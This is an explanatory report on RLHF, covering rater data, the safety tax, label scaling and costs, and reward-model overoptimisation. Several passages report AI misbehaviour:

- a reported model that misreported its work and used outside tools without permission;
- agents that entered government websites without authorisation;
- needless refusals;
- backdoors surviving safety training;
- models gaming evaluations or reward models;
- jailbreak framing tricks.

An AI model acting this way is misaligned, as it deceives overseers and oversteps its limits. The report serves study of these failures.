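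In tests on three models with 1.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, the method improved both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods. However, the guarantee covers only the average score that the cost model gives to answers on prompts like those in the data. A model can still pass if it gives one terrible answer among thousands of harmless ones, or if the cost model misses a kind of harm.

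### Where the gains came from

InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 in several ways at once. It had been trained on thousands of instructions with answers, had gone through reinforcement learning, and had learned from people's rankings. These differences make it harder to argue from RLHF's record that human involvement caused the improvement.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether any instruction data would work. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections that recast public language-processing datasets as written instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than one fine-tuned on demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, a much smaller set that was closer to what OpenAI's customers asked for. The public collections lean towards classification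 and question answering because a program can mark such tasks, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Instruction data of any kind still helped somewhat. The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a prompt written to make it follow instructions.

The comparison with the demonstration-only model comes closer to isolating the effect of the rankings. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to it about 73% of the time. The rankings also increased the share of TruthfulQA answers that an automatic grader counted as both true and informative. That share was 25% for the largest GPT-3, 27% for the demonstration-only model, and 75% with RLHF, or 69% when pre-training text was mixed in. The demonstrations had raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but mostly by teaching the model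 to give true answers that were uninformative.

The demonstration-only model was the least toxic of all, but labellers also liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote something very short or broken, and writing less can lower a model's toxicity score.

These results don't separate the effect of human judgement from that of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT was trained with both. The team did not test whether spending the ranking hours on writing more demonstrations would have worked as well. DPO provides some indirect evidence, because it did about as well with the same sort of preferences and no reinforcement-learning stage. That suggests most of the improvement came from the preferences and the algorithm was replaceable, but it leaves open whether the preferences had to come from people.

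### Raters as both target and yardstick

InstructGPT was trained to produce outputs that labellers prefer, and its main result, an 85% win rate, measures those same preferences. The result shows that the training worked as intended, but more comparisons of the same kind can't establish whether labellers' preferences were the right thing to train for.

Ouyang and colleagues hired labellers who had produced no training data, and these people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of particular contractors. But the new labellers came from the same agencies and did the same job. None of them had written the requests, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. To save money, only one labeller judged most comparisons.

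When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Its developers suspect that this habit of hedging came partly from telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows. A labeller who follows the same instructions during evaluation might well rate the hedging favourably.

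Safety was even harder to judge this way. At first the labellers marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the team stopped this because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. The team switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Most of these problems came up too rarely to show a statistically significant difference between models.

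The figure was similar in Anthropic's study, where crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that this result doesn't necessarily reflect performance on real tasks.

Measurements that don't depend on taste deserve more weight. A labeller can check a summary against its source, so the fall in invented content from 41% to 21% is reliable. TruthfulQA answers are also either right or wrong. RLHF improves results on such measures, but the gains are smaller than those in preference scores. It shows no improvement on bias, or on toxicity when the model isn't told to be respectful.

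### What the harmlessness labels contained

Other researchers have used the preference data Anthropic released to train more than 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) took about 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of those in which crowdworkers had picked the less harmful reply, and sorted the preferred replies by hand. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to produce a proper answer. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

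The crowdworkers' labels may still all be correct as relative judgements. A reward model can learn something from being told that one bad answer is less bad than another, but it learns little about what a good answer looks like if it rarely sees one. Bai and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Their workers steered the conversations towards bad behaviour, which the researchers thought was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

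The dataset does more harm when developers train a model to imitate its preferred replies, which is the first stage of the usual DPO recipe that Chehbouni and colleagues also followed. For most of the harmlessness examples, the model would be imitating harmful answers and non-answers.

The audit also found that the two halves of the data cover different topics. The helpful conversations, about 73% of the total, are often about cooking, history or holidays. The harmless ones are full of slurs and crime, and words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear in them more often than in the helpful half. A model trained on this data can wrongly learn that it should probably refuse questions that mention Muslims. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the data, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and found that needless refusals varied between demographic groups. Bai and colleagues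 saw the worst conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in models of that size, so larger ones may have less of this problem.

Needless refusal is a general side effect of training for harmlessness. The model learns to react to a word or topic instead of to what the user wants, so it might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process. A model that refused everything would get full marks on a test that contains only dangerous requests. To show that a model has become safer without becoming less useful, a developer also has to test it on harmless requests that look dangerous.

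### Surface changes, jailbreaks and lost variety

Chehbouni and colleagues also cite research suggesting that safety training mainly changes the style of a model's answers and leaves its underlying knowledge intact. InstructGPT's toxicity scores fit this view. The model wrote less offensive text than GPT-3 under one instruction and more under another, so it had kept the ability. The formula for the ideal policy is also consistent with this view, because it multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that can be tiny but is never zero, so training makes a bad answer rare without eliminating it.

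A jailbreak is a prompt that brings such an answer back, for example by putting a forbidden request inside a story or spreading it over several turns. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that language models remain open to some jailbreaks despite massive efforts to stop them. It also describes a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a "backdoor", a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers and training against hostile prompts could all fail to remove it, even in combination. Raters can only mark down behaviour they see, and the model doesn't show this behaviour without the trigger.

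In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long sequences of actions. The company credits new safety-training techniques and bases the finding on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. This is a real safety gain from training, although the overview doesn't attribute it to human preference labels.

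Safety tests have become harder to trust. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that can do this might behave better in tests than in real use, a risk that InstructGPT's evaluators had less reason to worry about.

RLHF can also make a model overconfident and its answers less varied. A base model is trained to predict text, so its probabilities should roughly match how often one piece of text follows another. RLHF then trains it to produce text that scores well. If one phrasing scores slightly higher than ten other good ones, the model scores best by using it every time, and only the KL penalty discourages this. The model's probabilities then reflect what raters like, which worsens its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is correct.

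InstructGPT's bias tests roughly measure the narrowing. The team recorded entropy, which is 1 when the model finds both sentences of a pair equally likely and 0 when it is certain of one. On sentences about mechanics and similar jobs, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.74, the demonstration-only model 0.50 and the RLHF model 0.62, so imitation narrowed the model more than RLHF did. Adding pre-training text brought the score back to 0.74. With the instruction to be respectful, however, InstructGPT scored 0.70 against GPT-3's 0.80, and Ouyang and colleagues remark that instructed models seem more certain whether or not their choice is a stereotype. The results show an unrequested shift towards certainty, part of which is reversible, but they don't test calibration, because neither sentence is the correct answer.

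### The tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and they learn this mostly from problems with checkable solutions. The question of an alignment tax has come up again for these models under the name "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this tax as any drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a large loss of capability from safety training. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of refusals, going through the data five times. Each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning in one version of the data and a long chain of thought in the other, SafeChain. They then tested the model on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted how many of 1,000 harmful questions it answered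 harmfully.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model almost perfectly safe on this test but left it worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

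Huang and colleagues' model has 32 billion parameters, which is between the two sizes at which Bai and colleagues found no tax, so the earlier result doesn't carry over to every kind of model and safety training. But Huang and colleagues did not use RLHF. They trained their model only to imitate refusals, without mixing in reasoning problems to preserve its other skills, the precaution that had rescued InstructGPT's test scores. A thousand examples of thinking briefly and then refusing may have taught the model to think briefly. The experiment measures the effect of adding safety training at the end without preserving the model's other skills.

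Results for two other models suggest that the data was the deciding factor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 1 point on the science test after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's text came from a closely related model and so already resembled what this model would write. The safety benefit was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and got no safer.

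Researchers have since proposed many ways to lower the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including using safety examples from an existing reasoning model and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. It also mentions a study in which shorter chains of thought gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, so brevity can't fully explain why the short refusals did so much damage. *SAVeR²* describes a method that aims to improve safety without reducing general ability. The method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally applies reinforcement learning with several automatic rewards. If methods like this succeed, they will show that safety training can leave general ability largely intact, but the reward will come from automatic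 checks rather than from people comparing answers.

The second row of the table may matter more for the claim about RLHF than the other three. Reasoning training alone raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. The original model had already been through instruction training, but it lost most of its caution while learning mathematics. Developers therefore have to preserve the safety they gain from human feedback during reasoning training, or restore it afterwards.

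### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. She said it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

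In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

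The tests of 2022 would not have caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, which lay in what it did during a long task and in how it reported this afterwards. Those tests checked for offensive text, invented facts and help with crimes, all of which a labeller can find by reading an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the preceding model, has separate sections for unsafe requests, jailbreaks, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. A model can improve on some of these and get worse on others, so anyone who calls a model safer needs to specify what improved.

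Public evidence does not show which training method caused the faults. Human preference labels could have contributed if raters liked confident reports of success. Automatic rewards for finishing a task could also have contributed, because they encourage a model to persist rather than stop and ask. AI supervision is another possible cause. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. Its successor may have been trained the same way. The faults might also have come from a combination of these methods, or from something else.

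GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than the model before it but less honest and less obedient. This counts against the expectation that safety keeps rising as models improve, though it does not make the model a failure of RLHF. OpenAI could not sell the model as a result. People kept an unsafe product off the market by testing the finished model and raising concerns, which is a different job from labelling answers.

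## How much each additional human label improves the model

Human labour scales if additional labels keep improving the model and developers can keep paying for them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to 33,207 prompts and the model improved a great deal, but that doesn't show how much more it would have improved with twice as many. To find out, researchers have to train the same model on different amounts of feedback, or on feedback collected in different ways.

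### Early gains, then a plateau

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) concluded that RLHF uses extra computing power less efficiently than pre-training does. They trained more than 20 models, using policies and reward models with 9 billion, 32 billion and 200 billion parameters.

Larger policies gained less from RLHF. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, it improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by an average of 4.4% on tests of mathematics, programming and science, but a 200-billion-parameter policy by only 1.9%. The reward model may have been too small for the larger policy, which was more than six times its size. If so, developers can't count on reusing one reward model for ever larger policies. But the gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, probably in part because stronger policies have fewer mistakes to fix.

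Training for longer didn't help much either. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for the policy. Its results on mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores for its answers kept rising. Generating more answers per prompt also soon stopped helping. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the 9-billion-parameter policy's average over five tests was 50.7 before RLHF, 53.5 with four answers per prompt and 53.6 with sixteen.

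This plateau is evidence about using one reward model for longer. It doesn't show that more human feedback stops helping, because those prompts came without new human labels. Hou and colleagues came closer to testing the value of labels when they varied the reward model's training data, using up to 11,000 mathematics questions. The reward model's ability to pick the best of several answers improved almost linearly with the number of questions. For a given number of examples, new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones, so a labelling budget is probably better spent on many different prompts than on many answers to a few. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which is a cleaner signal than a preference.

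On open-ended chat, where preferences did matter, the policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter reward model than with the 32-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted the noise in people's choices.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute stalled progress to reward hacking and to the policy's answers becoming too similar. They got better results with three changes that don't require more labels: selecting harder prompts, putting mathematics and coding early in training, and adding automatic checks.

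### Collecting labels while the model learns

In offline RLHF, people compare answers from the starting model, and the developer then trains a reward model and a policy without collecting more comparisons. The original comparisons become less useful as the policy improves, because many of them concern mistakes it no longer makes. In online RLHF, people compare the current policy's answers, and the developer updates both models after each batch of comparisons, before collecting the next.

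Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how many labels the online approach saves. Their team at Google DeepMind started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects from writing to science. For each prompt in a batch of 64, the policy writes 16 answers and a rater chooses between two of them. The algorithm then adjusts the reward model, and uses it to adjust the policy with this training signal:

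signal for an answer = P(preferred to the other answer) − ½ + ε

A response that is likely to win gets a positive signal and becomes more common, while one that is likely to lose gets a negative signal. The small constant ε, which the team calls an "affirmative nudge", raises every signal slightly. Without it, performance collapsed after some number of batches, a common problem in online RLHF.

The method also picks which two answers the rater sees. Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs, and labeling many of them would barely improve the reward model. Asghari and colleagues therefore attach 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting values. Each network estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first answer in a pair. The estimates tend to differ more where past labels haven't made clear which answer people prefer, so the rater gets the pair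 on which they vary most.

One prompt in the study asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a rater's choice between them would be useless for training the reward model. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice helps the reward model learn which reading people think is right.

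With online updates and this way of picking pairs, fewer than 20,000 choices matched offline RLHF on 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reported savings of two to five times. They also project that one million choices would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. To get there, they fitted this curve to each method's results:

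win rate against the starting model = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, each tenfold increase in labels removes the same fraction of the comparisons the model still loses, so returns diminish under both methods. The published savings imply that b is about twice as large for the online method, which is why its projected advantage keeps growing. But the team had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each. A billion offline labels is 5,000 times as many, and nobody knows whether the curve holds that far beyond the data.

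In this experiment, a reward model stood in for human raters. It was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it also scored the final win rates. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry rule, which is also built into the reward models in training. Real raters get tired, misread answers and hold different standards, so the saving with people could well be smaller. People would also slow training down, because collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and training has to wait for the raters in each one.

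### Written reviews from an expert

A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, however long the rater spent on it. Raters can give more information in a written review, by explaining what is wrong with an answer and why.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether reviews can make up for a shortage of experts. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write 1,000-word short stories. Stronger AI models stood in for human experts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a detailed review of each plan and scored it, and Claude Opus 4.1 did the same for each story.

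Ye and Benton first measured how much improvement was possible by training each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 samples. They then replaced the expert with a cheaper grader built from the same model as the policy. They trained this grader on a limited number of expert reviews and, in most versions, updated it during training with reviews of the policy's latest work. The table shows what share of the possible improvement each approach recovered.

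| How the cheaper grader learned | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's grading instructions alone | 39% | 8% |
| From a rubric based on expert reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on expert reviews | 100%, with 10 times fewer | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer |

Qwen3-8B also recovered the full improvement when the grader learned from more reviews, while still using a third as many expert samples as direct training. Putting the expert's advice in the grader's prompt needed the fewest reviews but recovered only about a third of the improvement. For Haiku 4.5, this method did no better than giving the grader the instructions alone.

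The expert's written comments helped the grader more than the scores did. When Ye and Benton trained the Qwen grader only on the scores, the policy began to exploit the grader's errors within 200 training steps of every update. A grader trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both.

Ye and Benton also tried sending the expert the samples that the grader found hardest, but this made no difference. That doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepMind result, because the two tests were very different. Ye and Benton chose samples from a pool of about 100 and tested selection only for graders that learn from their prompt, which can use just five to ten reviews. The DeepMind team selected a pair for each of thousands of prompts and updated the reward model's parameters each time.

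The study covers two tasks, with only one or two runs per method. In each task, a single AI model stood in for the experts, which Ye and Benton call a simplification of real expert preferences. When the stand-in, Opus 4.1, graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100. A developer who hires several human experts may also find that they apply different standards.

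### When raters disagree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To see what this does to the value of a label, suppose that one answer in each pair really is better and that each labeller picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% then means that each labeller is right about 84% of the time. By the standard formula from information theory, such a label carries about 0.36 bits, compared with 1 bit for a label that is always right. If agreement fell to 60%, labellers would be right 72% of the time and each label would carry 0.15 bits, so the developer would need more than twice as many labels to learn the same amount. Taking the majority answer of three people raises accuracy from 84% to 93%, but it triples the cost of labelling.

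Developers can recover some of the lost value without buying more labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Its method estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of votes, then gives contested pairs less weight. If five raters are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote gets a consistency score of 1 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.03. The training weight never falls below one half, so even an evenly split pair has some influence. Models trained this way did better than models trained by the usual methods.

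A vote count doesn't distinguish genuine disagreements from mistakes, and the method assumes that a true preference lies behind both. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists practised together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session, then scored 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities, from 1 to 5.

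Jafari and colleagues measured agreement among the psychiatrists with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 count as poor agreement. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087, for whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Pooling all eight qualities gave 0.269, so nearly three-quarters of the variation came from the raters and measurement error.

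Averaging several raters gives a more stable score. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the reliability of an average over k raters is

k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For three psychiatrists, this gives a reliability of about 0.52, in line with what Jafari and colleagues found. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, would take nine psychiatrists per answer, or 32 for the question about the chatbot's limits.

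The resulting average may not be useful, because the psychiatrists applied different standards. On that question, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained in an interview that an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the lenient one gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention disorders, so the labels were less reliable on the topic where a bad answer could do more harm.

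RLHF avoids part of this problem by using comparisons, since a strict rater and a lenient one can give different scores and still prefer the same answer. But these psychiatrists also seem to have disagreed about what makes a good answer. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for clarity about limits were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were practically unrelated (0.05). They would probably have disagreed on some comparisons too. Three people can't represent a profession, and the study didn't test comparisons directly, but its results are a good reason not to assume that hired experts will agree. Jafari and colleagues also cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report how often their raters agreed.

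### What human data costs

Labelling used to be cheap. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI was criticised for using outsourced Kenyan workers, who earned less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. By 2025, the data company Surge AI was paying around $30 an hour, according to The Verge's feature *Feeding the machine*.

Much of the demand is now for professionals. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to judge and improve AI models' work, and around 30,000 are active on its platform each week, according to a feature excerpted on beSpacific. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from AI developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

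In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. Mercor sells that knowledge, so Foody has an interest in the claim, but customers' spending so far supports it.

Whether this is a lot of money depends on the comparison. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power used to train that year's leading models. This estimate counts only the final training runs, not the earlier experiments. The research group Epoch AI found that final runs made up a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.

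Once the experiments are included, computing costs far more than human data. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training computing and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. The other $2.9 billion covered everything else, including salaries, so human data must have cost less than research computing. The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. According to The Verge's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, AI companies spend an estimated $10 billion a year on data and workers, about as much as Anthropic now spends on computing in three months.

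For smaller developers, human-produced training data can cost much more than computing. Zhu and Kang describe SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries and was trained with $360 of computing. They estimate that its 600 training examples would cost about $60,000 if people produced them at $100 each. The $100 is their assumption, but even at $10 each the examples would cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

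Some of this money pays for training environments rather than labels. These are simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks, often with an automatic check at the end. Epoch AI reports that Mercor, Surge and other suppliers of human data have moved into building them. Experts still do much of the work, but by designing tasks, so the growth of these companies overstates the growth of RLHF labelling. Some researchers doubt that labelling drives much progress. One rough guess is that capping each company's spending on individual human labels at about $100 million a year would slow AI progress by less than a quarter.

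### Why expert time is the tightest limit

A large developer can afford far more labels than the 2022 projects used, and online collection makes each label more useful. The number of labels is therefore unlikely to limit training on short answers that an ordinary reader can judge. Label quality limits it more, especially where people disagree about what a good answer is, because buying more labels from the same raters only measures the disagreement more precisely.

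For long and specialised work, the scarcest resource is the time of people who can judge it. The contractors who compared clips of simulated robots in 2017 usually took less than five seconds over each pair. At five seconds each, 20,000 judgements take 28 hours. Checking what an AI agent did over several hours of work, including the files it changed and whether its report was honest, could easily take an expert an hour, which is 720 times as long. At that rate, 20,000 judgements would take about ten years of full-time work. Ye and Benton's largest reduction in expert samples was 50-fold, but it achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. The methods that kept most or all of the improvement reduced expert samples by 20-fold at best.

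Written feedback helps, but it doesn't close that gap. Cutting 100,000 expert reviews to 10,000 still leaves 5,000 hours of work if each review takes half an hour, and few people are qualified to review a plan for alignment research. A company can spread the work over more experts, but the labels may then mix several standards. It can also have people judge a small sample and train an AI grader to handle the rest, as Ye and Benton did. The result then depends on how faithfully the grader has learned the experts' judgement.

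## How training exploits errors in the reward model and in human judgement

A reward model can misdirect training by giving a high score to an answer that the raters would have rejected, or by accurately copying the raters' judgement when they are mistaken. Either kind of error does more damage in training than you would expect from testing the reward model, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including overrated answers.

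More labels help the reward model predict what raters prefer, but they don't correct the raters' own mistakes. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training on more of their comparisons will only make the reward model reproduce that preference more exactly.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model's errors in copying human judgement are expensive to measure, because people have to keep rating the policy's answers during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the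 smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

The small models' scores kept climbing. The gold scores climbed at first, then levelled off and fell.

One of the test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Here Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. From 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which got a much lower gold score. Results for single questions jump around, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

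true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and a true reward of zero is the starting model's average. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the results, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. True reward is highest at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and it is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.5:

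| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 (the peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

At a distance of 9, this policy is worse than it was before training, although the reward model scores it higher than ever.

The curve has some predictive power. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues used results for up to 1,000 answers per question to choose a slightly different formula, which then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

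Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for the ground truth. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Why true quality falls

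According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues describe several ways this can happen, two of which seem to explain most of their results.

One kind of error is noise. If each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, then picking the highest score partly means picking a large positive error. When the errors vary as much as the quality does, only half of any gain in score is real. Ordinary noise makes the improvement smaller than it looks, but it can't make true quality go down while the score goes up.

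Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the longer answer was better in nearly every labelled pair, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better. The policy then keeps making its answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen InstructGPT-style models do this in other experiments.

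### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In the reinforcement-learning runs, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β shrank as the reward model grew. A smaller β makes the peak later and higher. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from a distance of 2.72 to 4.48 and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training once on 8,000 gave much better results, so the improvement came from the new judgements rather than the extra training.

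Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. The larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. This is weak evidence that RLHF scales with model size, because they tested only two policies, both tiny by current standards. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

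How much do extra comparisons buy? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule from information theory:

largest possible gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. While K is below log M, the developer can still improve the model by raising K, but raising it past log M only risks overoptimisation. K should therefore grow in step with log M, which means that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In the rule's simplest form, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by about 40%.

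Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and training reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The rule fitted well, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. But they only selected among a fixed model's answers and didn't train a policy, and the theory assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the larger savings that the Google DeepMind team projected for labels collected during training.

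### Stopping early and collecting fresh labels

The obvious remedy for overoptimisation is to stop training when the true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL distance from the starting model, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. They add that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds, both remedies prevent the true reward from falling after its peak without making the peak higher.

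Outside such an experiment, there is no gold model to show when the peak has passed. In their 2022 study, Bai and colleagues found a simple substitute. They split their human comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained a policy against one model while using the other only to score it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's particular errors.

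This check needs no extra labels, but Bai and colleagues caution that the two reward models may share faults. Both learned from the same pool of raters. If those raters tend to like flattery, both models will score it highly, and the check won't reveal the problem.

Collecting fresh labels during training attacks copying errors more directly. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula gains an extra term:

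extra true reward = β × d × log k

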